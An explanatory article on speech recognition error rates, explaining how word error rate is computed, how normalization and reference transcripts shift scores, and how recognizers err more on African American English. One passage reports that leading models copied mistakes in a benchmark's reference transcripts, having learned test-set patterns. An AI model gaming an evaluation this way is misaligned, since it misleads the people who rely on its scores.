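# Unequal error rates in speech recognition and what accuracy should mean for high-stakes use

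## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. Phones, meeting tools and call centers routinely use it. It makes more mistakes for speakers of some dialects and accents than for others, and so do human transcribers. In one study, a Philadelphia court reporter, whose job is to produce the official record of testimony, transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood". The speaker meant that a man is not usually in that neighborhood, but a judge reading the transcript would think the speaker was planning to go there with someone else.

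How much such an error matters depends on who reads the transcript and how they use it. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, name healthcare, probation and law enforcement among the sectors adopting ASR. Courts and broadcasters are adopting it too.

- Court records: appeal judges mostly work from the transcript of a trial, since they were not in the room.
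- Police interviews: investigators and lawyers quote the written version of what a suspect or witness said.
- Probation: the UK's Ministry of Justice has a tool, Justice Transcribe, that transcribes and summarizes probation meetings.
- Medical notes: "ambient scribes" record a consultation and draft the note that later clinicians rely on.
- Captions: deaf and hard-of-hearing people use them to follow a lesson, a meeting or a public hearing as it happens.

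A dialect has its own grammar, words and sounds, while an accent is only a way of pronouncing words. A Scot and a Texan can read the same standard English sentence aloud in different accents. African American English (AAE), which some sources call AAVE or Black English, is a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak. One of its rules is the habitual "be". "He be working" means that he usually works, while "He working" means that he is at work now. AAE speakers can leave out "is", as in "He working", roughly where other English speakers could shorten it to "'s". They keep it where it can't be shortened, as in "I know where he is". AAE speakers also often use "don't" with "he" and "she". Combined with the habitual "be", this gives the grammatical sentence "He don't be in that neighborhood", which means that he usually isn't there.

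### From sound to words

For decades engineers built recognizers out of three parts and trained each part separately. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, list them as an acoustic model, a pronunciation model and a language model. The acoustic model takes the recording in very short slices and estimates which speech sounds each slice could be. The pronunciation model is a dictionary that spells each word as a string of sounds. The language model deals only in text. Engineers build it from a large body of writing, and it supplies an estimate of how likely any word is to follow the words before it. A search program then looks for the sequence of words that makes this product largest:

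P(audio | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second measures how common the word string is, regardless of the recording. A low enough second factor can outweigh a high first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stretch of audio fits "he don't be" twice as well as it fits "he won't be", but that "he won't be" appears fifty times as often in the language model's training text. The product is then twenty-five times larger for "he won't be", so the transcript will contain that phrase.

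Most current systems are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network replaces the three parts. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers on recordings paired with transcripts until the network maps audio straight to text. Tabrej and colleagues report that OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts that are not guaranteed to be accurate.

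The designs differ in how they deal with time, since a second of speech may hold one word or five. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives every slice of audio a probability for each letter, plus a "blank" for no letter. The program then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so that "CC-A-TT", with hyphens for blanks, becomes "CAT". Each slice gets its prediction independently of the letters already chosen. CTC therefore learns little about which words go together, and developers often bolt on a separate language model, adding its score to the network's:

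log P(text) = log P_network(text | audio) + α log P_language(text)

Here α is a weight that the developers choose, and the formula is the earlier product written in logarithms. An encoder-decoder system such as Whisper does not need a separate language model, because it learns one from its training transcripts. Its encoder condenses the audio, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, with the probability of each piece depending on the audio and the text so far. The transducer, which combines features of both designs, is common in live transcription because it can emit words before the speaker has finished.

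Older and newer systems both output a probable sequence of words, and they rely more on probability where the sound is faint or the grammar is rare in the training data. Harrington and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on thirteen young British men with West Yorkshire or East Midlands accents, some of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. The recordings were good, made in a quiet room with a microphone at each speaker's neck and one person talking at a time. One man said "I were like- just messing about", where "I were" is normal northern English grammar. The software produced "I don't like just messing about". It also changed another speaker's "for long time" to "for a long time". The researchers interpreted insertions like this "a" as the system making speech grammatical. The added "a" doesn't change the meaning, but the first error turns a description of what the man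 was doing into a statement that he dislikes it.

### Counting the errors

Scoring a transcript requires a correct one to compare it with. A person writes this reference transcript, often by repairing a machine's draft, and a program lines up the two texts word by word. A wrong word in place of the right one is a substitution. A reference word with nothing opposite it is a deletion, and an extra word in the machine's text is an insertion. Word error rate (WER) adds the three counts and divides by the length of the reference:

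WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference transcript. The program lines up the two texts in a way that gives the fewest errors. In a made-up example, a witness says "My brother be at work by nine, so ask them", which is ten words, and the machine transcript reads "My brother will be at work by night ask them".

| Reference | My | brother | | be | at | work | by | nine | so | ask | them |
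|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | My | brother | will | be | at | work | by | night | | ask | them |
| Error | | | I | | | | | S | D | | |

One substitution, one deletion and one insertion over ten words make a WER of 3/10, or 30%. The inserted "will" turns a habit into a single future occasion, which could matter a good deal to the brother. Yet this error counts the same as the missing "so", which is usually the first objection critics of WER raise.

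The same method applies to the Philadelphia sentence. The system replaced "He" with "We", "don't" with "going", and "that" with "this", and it inserted "to". Four errors over six reference words give an error rate of 67%.

The same transcript can be scored with the same total number of errors but different numbers of each type. One of Harrington and colleagues' speakers said "What I would change about hometown", and the machine transcribed it as "Why would we change the hometown". A program can count four substitutions there, or two substitutions, a deletion and an insertion. Both total four errors, so the WER is the same. The researchers avoided some of this ambiguity by hand, letting a single substitution cover several words. When "summer's" was transcribed as "some of us", they counted one error, where standard scoring would have counted one substitution and two insertions. By their count,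 the transcripts contained 1,341 errors, around 10% of the content. Substitutions made up 59%, deletions about 37% and insertions about 4%.

The "summer's" example also shows how WER can exceed 100%. Substitutions and deletions together can never outnumber the reference words, because each one uses up a reference word, but there is no limit on insertions. If "summer's" were the whole recording, there would be three errors over one reference word, a WER of 300%. Scores above 100% also occur in practice. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), a study of adolescent health communication in Ghana, the general-purpose model Gemma-3n scored 141.1% on fifty samples of Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A model specialized for Dagbani scored 56.4% on the same test set. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded far from the microphone, publishes such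 scores uncapped because they point to invented text, words that match nothing in the audio.

Sellers of transcription often quote accuracy instead of WER. "95% accuracy" usually means a WER of 5%, or one error for every twenty words. By the same arithmetic, the Dagbani result is an accuracy of minus 41%. People talk fast enough that even a 5% WER produces many errors a minute. The 1,341 errors in the British study came from thirteen extracts of about five minutes each, or roughly twenty errors a minute, and half that rate would still be ten a minute.

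Before counting errors, scorers usually clean both texts so that formatting differences don't count. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a typical routine for English that removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", turns "zero" into "0", and standardizes spelling. Other languages need their own rules. For Greek, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, had to write rules for accent marks and the two ways of writing a lower-case sigma. Two WERs are comparable only if scorers cleaned the texts in the same way.

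### Current scores

The usual place to compare systems is the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2023. Its main English table ranks systems by their average WER over several test sets, which are weighted equally regardless of how many hours of speech they contain. On 25 November 2026, Harrington and colleagues found that the best average was about 4.4%. In 2005, the best systems made errors on 20 to 30% of words. The 4.4% average includes both read and spontaneous speech. The leading system's WER was around 2% for people reading aloud and between 5% and 12% for people talking spontaneously.

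The spread shows up within single systems. The developers of *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), an open model for spoken conversation, published its WER on each of the leaderboard's test sets. These are seven of them, at the more accurate of two settings:

| Test set | Kind of speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 3.19% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings, part prepared | 3.56% |
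| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 4.89% |
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks, noisier | 7.19% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 11.65% |
| AMI | Workplace meetings | 13.54% |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 14.04% |

The average over all the sets was 8.28%, which is not close to the rate for either the audiobooks or the meetings. The difference between read and spontaneous speech doesn't fully explain the results, since the software does almost as well on the financial meetings as on the clean audiobooks, but its results on ordinary conversation are reliably among the worst. People who talk without a script restart sentences, talk over their own hesitations and barely pronounce small words. Harrington and colleagues point out that speakers often reduce a pronoun to one unstressed vowel, which leaves the software little sound to go on. In their data, pronouns were the words the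 software most often got wrong and most often dropped. Police interviews and medical consultations are conversation of this kind.

Leaderboard figures also need a date. Petrocheilos and colleagues reported an average of 4.26% for their system on the board's eight public English sets, which placed it eleventh on 11 September 2026. That result and first place at about 4.4% in November do not fit on one fixed scale, most likely because what the average covers has changed. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that adding or removing test sets changes both the average and the ranking. Figures differ even more between boards. In September, a system from the Chinese company StepFun scored 1.7% on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming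 speech-to-text spot* (2026).

The Open ASR Leaderboard began to report results by accent only in May 2026, when Hugging Face introduced separate averages for American and non-American accents and for scripted and conversational speech. It also added test recordings that it keeps private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. It left these private sets out of the default average and withheld scores for individual sets to stop developers from targeting one accent. A hospital choosing software for Indian English speakers could then see how a system did on all "non-US" accents together, but not on Indian English alone. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced two more varieties in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. The March 2026 list of test sets in Srivastav and colleagues' paper includes one large source of AAE, the 159 hours of sociolinguistic interviews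 in CORAAL, which count only toward a separate ranking for recordings longer than thirty seconds.

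## What word error rate leaves out, and who decides what was said

Word error rate (WER) measures how closely a machine's text matches a reference transcript, word by word. The calculation uses neither the recording nor the meaning of either text. Treating WER as a measure of how well the software recognized someone's speech assumes that all errors matter about equally and that the reference matches what the person said. Both assumptions often fail, and the counting rules leave the scorer more choices than the formula suggests.

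### Every word weighs the same

Harrington and colleagues illustrate equal weighting with the sentence "I was at home" and three faulty transcripts of it.

| Transcript | Type of error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | Substitution | 25% |
| I was home | Deletion | 25% |
| I was not at home | Insertion | 25% |

If a speaker in a police interview says "I was at home," transcripts that read "He was at home," "I was not at home" and "I was home" each have one error over four reference words, a word error rate of 25%. The first gives the speaker's alibi to someone else and the second contradicts it. The third, which only drops "at," does no harm.

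In their recordings of young British men, the software swapped one pronoun for another in seventeen places inside an otherwise correct stretch, as when "both of us" became "both of you". Elsewhere it turned "York" into "New York". Each of these would count as one error, and so would a dropped "um". Hesitations and words like "yeah" made up about a fifth of everything the software left out. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025), a technical paper on scoring meetings, makes a similar contrast between a missing filler and a missing negation, but sets the matter aside because it deals only with errors that an algorithm can detect reliably. Equal weighting has lasted in large part because a program can detect a missing word, but nobody can judge how much the word matters without knowing what the transcript is for.

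Standard scoring also counts some single mistakes as several errors, as it did with "summer's" and "some of us". When the software transcribes Barnoldswick, a town in northern England, as "battles were considered", that counts as three errors. Harrington and colleagues count it as one, which is closer to the number of times recognition failed. The standard count is closer to the number of words an editor would have to fix. A speaker who mentions several unfamiliar towns will have a much higher error rate under standard scoring.

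At very high values, word error rate no longer tracks how useful a transcript is. Some systems occasionally get stuck and print the same word until they reach a length limit. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, point out that a hundred repeats of one word hinder a reader less than a hundred errors in different places, so their scoring program counts at most four extra words in a row. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes two hypothetical systems, one that outputs one wrong word for every word spoken and one that outputs two. They score 100% and 200%, but their transcripts are equally worthless.

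### One output, several scores

Scorers clean the reference transcript and the software's transcript before comparing them, and how they do this can affect the score more than what the software wrote. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference reads "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!" and the software's version reads "hactar analyzed that the answer isn't 42."

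| Cleaning | Errors that remain | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | The capital H, the spelling of "analysed", "is not" (two errors), "forty two" (two errors) | 6/9 = 67% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | All of these except the capital H | 5/9 = 56% |
| Whisper's rules for English | None | 0% |

Whisper's rules also standardize spelling, contractions and numbers, which makes the two sentences identical. The effect is large on real recordings too. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports that the large Whisper model had a word error rate of 68.49% on raw text of cockpit speech and 52.08% after the English cleaning.

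OpenAI's developers wrote the most widely used rules for cleaning up transcripts before scoring. They did so by looking for harmless differences that plain scoring counted as Whisper's errors. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, they reported that the rules cut WER by up to half on several datasets, and they warned that the rules might favor Whisper's own style. The full set covers only English. For Sudanese Arabic, *What Is in a WER?* (2026) found that differences in spelling convention accounted for 4.9 to 7.1 points of WER, and that Whisper's basic cleaning for other languages removed at most one of those points.

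Numbers can inflate word error rate even in English. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, show that Whisper's normalization rules turn "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors against a three-word reference. A correct transcript of "One hundred, two, one, one" gets a word error rate of 400%, because the rules fuse the reference into the single number 10211. Strings like these are common in dosages, times and case numbers.

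Number formats can also reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on Polish speeches from the European Parliament with and without a prompt that made it write numbers as words. Against a reference that also had its numbers in words, the word error rate was lower with the prompt (7.52%) than without it (7.85%). Once they converted the numbers in the transcripts and the reference to digits, it was higher with the prompt (7.23%) than without it (6.97%). The prompt had made Whisper slightly less accurate, but the mismatch in number formats had hidden this.

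Heavier cleaning of a transcript isn't always better. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) is about software that labels what each utterance does in a conversation, such as asking or agreeing. The usual cleaning removed clues that this software relies on. A few control runs suggested that light cleaning does little damage if it keeps punctuation and short acknowledgments like "mm-hmm". In a police interview, "mm-hmm" can be a person's whole answer to a question.

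The rules also change over time. Artificial Analysis revised its cleaning in February, April and May 2026, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, and the last two revisions made the program accept more variants as equivalent. An unchanged transcript could therefore score better in May than in March.

After cleaning and counting, the scorer still has to combine many recordings into one figure. There are two common ways, which *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) writes out. With e for the errors in a recording, N for its reference words and n for the number of recordings:

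pooled WER = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

averaged WER = (e₁/N₁ + e₂/N₂ + … + eₙ/Nₙ) / n

Word error rate (WER) for a set of recordings can be pooled, which gives every word the same weight, or averaged across recordings, which gives every recording the same weight. In a hypothetical case file, one long statement has 95 errors in 1,900 words, and four short calls have 10 errors in 25 words each. The pooled WER is 135/2,000, or 6.75%, while the average of one 5% and four 40%s is 33%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled one hides the high error rate in the calls, and averaging can give a one-word answer as much weight as an hour of testimony.

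Artificial Analysis weights recordings by their length to stop large numbers of short clips from dominating its scores. But with this weighting, a few bad stretches can account for much of the total error. In one of the Sudanese Arabic tests, 6 of 369 clips contained 23% of one Whisper version's word errors. Scorers can also average by speaker. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of speakers whose condition affects their articulation, reports that one way of adapting a model had an advantage in the pooled figures that disappeared when each of six speakers counted equally.

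### The reference is somebody's judgment

Some reference transcripts are wrong. VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, is one of the test sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, ran four recognizers on it and flagged every place where all four agreed on a wording that differed from the reference. The flags covered about 3% of the reference words and appeared in 40% of the clips. On a subset that people had also checked, 93% of the flagged errors matched errors that the people had found. In one typical error, the reference leaves out an audible "Thank you" before "Mr President".

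Lebryk and colleagues then looked at what eleven widely used models wrote at the flagged places. The six models with the lowest WER, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the reference's mistakes. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or higher reproduced 10% or fewer. Many of the models stopped copying the mistakes when a synthetic voice unconnected with the test set spoke the same words, so they could transcribe the words correctly but had learned patterns specific to the test set. A model can score below 3% WER on this set only by copying some of its errors.

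Correcting the reference transcripts changes the scores substantially. Artificial Analysis reports in *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) that average WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22 after it checked and corrected the transcripts by hand. It dropped a third set, recordings of meetings, because correcting those transcripts would have required too many judgment calls.

Those judgment calls include matters of style, where two careful people can write different things and both be right. A verbatim transcript keeps every filler, stutter and repetition, while what the industry calls a "non-verbatim" transcript is lightly edited to make it easier to read. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) ordered both kinds for sixteen hours of American podcasts. They scored the same machine output against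 each, and against a combined reference that accepted either version wherever the two differed.

| System | Verbatim reference | Tidied reference | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's transcription service | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% |
| Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% |
| Rev, tidied mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% |

Rev, a transcription company, has two modes whose ranking depends on which reference is used for scoring, and they score nearly the same when either style counts as correct. Removing fillers, stutters, repetitions and phrases like "you know" did not solve the problem, as it only lowered OpenAI's error rate against the verbatim reference to 9.23%. The researchers work for Rev, and Rev's transcribers wrote both references, so the comparison between companies may favor Rev, but this doesn't affect the comparison between columns.

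### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

The choice of what to write down gets harder when the speaker's dialect has no settled spelling and its grammar differs from what transcribers learned at school. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, took 27 recordings from CORAAL, about ten hours of interviews with AAE speakers, and compared six transcripts of them:

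- The original CORAAL transcript, which researchers familiar with AAE wrote and then corrected in several rounds.
- A verbatim transcript from Rev's human transcribers.
- A second one from Rev, this time with "Other African American" in the order's accent field, which the researchers hoped would draw transcribers who knew the dialect.
- A verbatim transcript from Amberscript, another transcription company.
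- The output of Rev's own recognizer.
- The output of Whisper.

They first compared the human transcripts in pairs, treating one as the reference and the other as machine output. The WER ranged from about 10% to about 20%. The closest pair was the two transcripts ordered from Rev, which differed by about 10% even though the company used the same style guide and audio for both. The furthest apart were CORAAL and Amberscript. A machine that copied one professional's transcript perfectly would still have a WER of 10% to 20% against another's. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 2.57% between human transcribers of the same broadcasts. Radio speech is mostly planned and clear, while the CORAAL interviews are conversation, so dialect explains only part of that difference, and the two studies can't show how much.

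Heuser and colleagues then wrote automatic tests for three sources of disagreement. The first is verbatim style, where one transcript has an "um", a false start or a repeated word and the other doesn't. The second is grammar, where one transcript has an AAE form and the other has the standard one. The third is reduced forms, such as "gonna" against "going to". Verbatim style accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar, and reduced forms accounted for very few. According to McNamara and colleagues, the three together made up just under 30% of all the differences. The rest would include mishearings, typing errors and choices that the tests did not cover. The grammar figure is probably too low, since some AAE features don't show up in spelling or are hard for a program to detect.

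The two machines' WER moved by about five points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. Rev's recognizer was closest to Rev's own transcribers, whose work it was trained on, so a system can score better by sharing the reference writer's habits. Rev's human and machine transcripts differed from the linguists' version in grammar more than most other pairs of transcripts differed from each other. The researchers suspect the cause is Rev's style guide, which tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Those two instructions can conflict when the speaker uses AAE. A transcriber who learned at school that "he working" is a mistake will correct it, while one who knows the dialect may leave it as spoken.

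A reference transcript can also have gaps. Harrington and colleagues left 69 passages out of the scoring because three trained listeners couldn't settle what the speaker had said. The 10% error figure therefore doesn't cover the words the software supplied for 57 of those passages, and nobody knows whether those words are right. An investigator with a poor recording may care most about passages like these.

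### Is "they were" an error?

Suppose a witness says "They was gonna wait for him" and the machine writes "They were going to wait for him". Scored against a verbatim reference, the transcript has three errors in six words, a WER of 50%. If the scorer's cleaning expands "gonna" in the reference to "going to", the only remaining error is "were" for "was", one in seven words, or 14%. If the person who wrote the reference also tidied the grammar, the WER is zero. Harrington and colleagues, who encountered the same substitution, consider it to have less impact than most because it standardizes the grammar and keeps the meaning. But Heuser and colleagues put this kind of change in the category, of their three, that they rank as most likely to misrepresent a speaker.

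In a court record, standardizing "they was" should count as an error. The change doesn't affect who waited or when, but the record exists to preserve the witness's words, and lawyers may quote them. A system that makes this change is also likely to standardize the habitual "be", which often changes the meaning. However, speakers may not want their everyday speech on a formal record, and Heuser and colleagues accept that someone at a trial might prefer "going to" over "gonna". That is a good argument for standardizing pronunciation, since "gonna" and "going to" mean the same thing, but a weaker one for standardizing grammar. In either case, the choice should be the speaker's. The linguist Bucholtz, whom Heuser and colleagues cite, describes transcribers who clean up people's speech as a favor to them.

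For a caption, the answer depends on the rules. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, requires verbatim captions on recorded programs and wants as little paraphrasing as possible in live ones. Most deaf and hard-of-hearing people also prefer verbatim captions. By that standard "they were" is an error, though a viewer following the story would still understand it. The regulator also requires capitals and punctuation, which cleaning removes before anyone computes WER. A good WER therefore can't show that captions meet the rule.

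Leaving out "was" or "um" is not an error in a meeting note. People want to know who will wait for whom, and keeping every such word would make the note less useful. That changes if the note is later used as evidence, for instance in a grievance about what someone said at the meeting.

One way around the problem is to keep both versions. For *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022), transcribers wrote each dialect word alongside its standard equivalent. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) has two references for each dialect recording, one in dialect and one in Standard German, and classifies each word of the software's output as identical to the standard text, different but valid, or wrong. A court and a note-taking company could then score the same output by different standards. Merging the versions into one lenient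 reference, as McNamara and colleagues did for podcasts, would suit the company but not the court, because if either "they was" or "they were" counts as correct, a system that rewrites every AAE sentence into standard grammar is not penalized.

### How far the defense of WER holds

A program can compute WER for hundreds of hours of transcripts without human judges, and the same two texts scored under the same rules always give the same number. Srivastav and colleagues compared 86 systems on twelve datasets, using one set of text-cleaning rules, and published the scripts, so anyone with the open models can rerun the test. A panel of human judges could not do that for every new model. Kuhn and colleagues add that word-by-word comparison is a sensible test because ASR systems aim to produce verbatim text. They also say that a text with fewer errors should be easier to understand.

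Random mistakes in a reference transcript should raise every system's WER by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged, but differences of style favor whichever system shares the reference's style. Sedukhin and Kostin relabeled a Russian test set to accept several correct versions, then tracked a model's scores as it trained on recordings from the same dataset. The scores moved differently under the new labels than under the old ones with cleaning. They concluded that models often learn a dataset's labeling habits, which creates an illusion of improvement.

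How well WER matches human judgment depends largely on how the text is cleaned. For *mu-bench* (2026), native speakers in five locales rated machine transcripts of 300 utterances as having no error, a minor error or a significant one. Nearly every utterance they considered wrong had a WER above zero. But they found errors in only 19% to 46% of the utterances with a WER above zero, since WER also counts harmless changes such as "hey" for "hi". With the best possible cutoff, agreement between WER and the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 on raw text, 0.40 after Whisper's cleaning and 0.67 after cleaning by a large language model. The last figure is respectable for so crude a measure, but it is a best case, because the researchers chose the cutoff on the same data.

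WER is therefore reliable for large differences between systems on the same recordings. In the March 2026 version of the Open ASR Leaderboard, the first system averaged 5.42% and a weaker one in the published extract averaged 8.96%, and a buyer can reasonably trust that order. But the top ten all fell between 5.42% and 6.05%, and their order could easily change under a different but equally reasonable set of rules. Number formatting alone can move a score by more than two points, and when Artificial Analysis corrected the VoxPopuli reference transcripts, one system improved by 5.4 points while another got 1.4 points worse.

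The choice of reference transcript also affects comparisons between speaker groups. References tidied into standard grammar lower the measured error rate for AAE speakers if the software also standardizes their grammar, and raise it if the software writes what they said. This has little effect on speakers of standard English, because their grammar is the same in both versions. Since the choice of human transcript changed the machines' scores on AAE by about five points, an error gap of that size means little until the researchers report who wrote the references and how they told the transcribers to handle grammar.

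## Machine error rates by dialect and accent

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through the speech recognition services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The mean WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This sixteen-point gap is about three times the difference that the choice of reference transcript made for AAE. The companies have since updated their services, so the figures are out of date. The researchers' explanation for the gap still influences later work, though a study from November 2026 suggests that it is incomplete.

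### The 2020 audit

Koenecke and colleagues took their 73 Black speakers from three sites in CORAAL, the collection of interviews that Heuser and colleagues later used to compare six transcripts. The sites were Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. The 42 white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks, then matched the two sets by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. This gave them 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in total.

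Before scoring, the researchers changed "aks" to "ask" and "gonna" to "going to", and removed filler words and swear words, which the five services handle differently. These changes keep many differences in transcription style from counting as errors, but differences in grammar still count.

All five services made nearly twice as many errors on the Black speakers' snippets as on the white speakers'. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%, possibly because it transcribed live instead of waiting for the end of the snippet. Men had higher error rates than women in both groups, by four percentage points among white speakers (21% and 17%) and eleven among Black speakers (41% and 30%).

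Average error rates understate the disparity in the worst transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is unusable, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced unusable transcripts, against 1.6% of the white speakers'. That is a fourteenfold difference, compared with a twofold difference in average WER. The larger difference should matter more to a detective or an appeal judge who relies on one passage.

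Rochester does not fit the pattern. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, but only 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18% and Humboldt's 15%. To find out why, a linguist who knew AAE went through 150 snippets, 50 from each site with Black speakers, and counted the features of AAE pronunciation and grammar. Dividing by the number of words gives the dialect density:

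dialect density = AAE features / words

One Princeville speaker said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist counted three features of pronunciation and two of grammar: a dropped final consonant in "at", a "d" sound at the start of "that", a weakened "r" in "Enterprise", the missing plural "s" on "name", and the "done" that marks a completed action. Five features in thirteen words is a density of 0.38 per word, which is very high. The average density was 0.047 in Rochester, 0.088 in Washington and 0.19 in Princeville, and the error rates rose in the same order. Snippets with a higher density also tended to have a higher word error rate, and men's snippets had a higher density than women's (0.13 against 0.096). The Rochester interviewees used few features of African American English, and the services transcribed them about as well as white Californians,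 so the higher error rates were probably caused by the dialect and not by something common to all Black speakers' voices.

The weakest part of the design is that every Black speaker lived in the East and every white speaker in California, so part of the gap could be regional. The researchers reply that WER rose with dialect density, and that Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates although one is the state capital and the other is rural. The Princeville interviews were also recorded on cassette tape in 2004, which may explain some of the errors there.

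### Why the researchers blamed the acoustic model

The recognizers of the time generally had separate acoustic and language models, and Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which one was failing. They first checked vocabulary by listing every word that appeared in each service's transcripts. Those lists included 98% to 99% of the words spoken by both groups, so missing words could not explain the gap.

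They then tested language models. The companies kept theirs private, so the researchers used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and computed a score called perplexity. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −[log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1) )

Each P is the probability that the model assigns to a word given the words before it. The result is roughly the number of words that could reasonably come next, so a low score means predictable text. GPT-2 scored 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', and the other two models also scored lower on the Black speakers' words. The researchers think this is partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words, 5,651 against 6,280.

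Sentences with AAE grammar gave the opposite result. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "He's a pastor." "Where they from?" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 for "Where are they from?" Sentences like these were too rare to raise the average.

For the last test, the researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

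| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

When the words are the same, the remaining differences are in how people said them, including vowel length, rhythm and pitch. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap arose mainly in the acoustic models and that the companies had probably trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

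The test shows that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap, but it can't rule out an effect of grammar. It included only phrases that a white speaker had also said, which excluded nearly all AAE grammar. The abstract's claim that the gap was "equally large" on these phrases is true of the ratio of error rates, but the average gap across the five services was about ten percentage points, against sixteen for the full snippets. Grammar might explain some of that six-point difference, but the test can't establish this, because short, common phrases were also easier for everyone.

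### Where the gap stands now

None of the newer audits described here repeats the 2020 design on the companies' current services. The closest is *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022. All the speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, so the groups did not differ by region. Four were Black, four white, four Mexican American, and four Yakama, a Native American people. They read single words inside the frame "write ___ today". The mean WER was 20% for Black speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Mexican Americans and 21% for Yakama speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers was ten points for Google, two for Amazon and zero for IBM, but IBM's WER for Mexican American speakers was 35%. With four people to a group, one unusual voice can move an average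 by several points.

The best evidence on current open models comes from Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings from the Fair-Speech dataset, in which Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group in all nine models. How much the gap has closed since 2020 depends on whether it is measured as the difference between error rates or as their ratio.

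| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, conversation (Koenecke and colleagues) | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| The same services, identical short phrases | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Four companies in 2022, word lists (Scott and colleagues) | 20% | 15% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, read sentences (Ginjala and colleagues) | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
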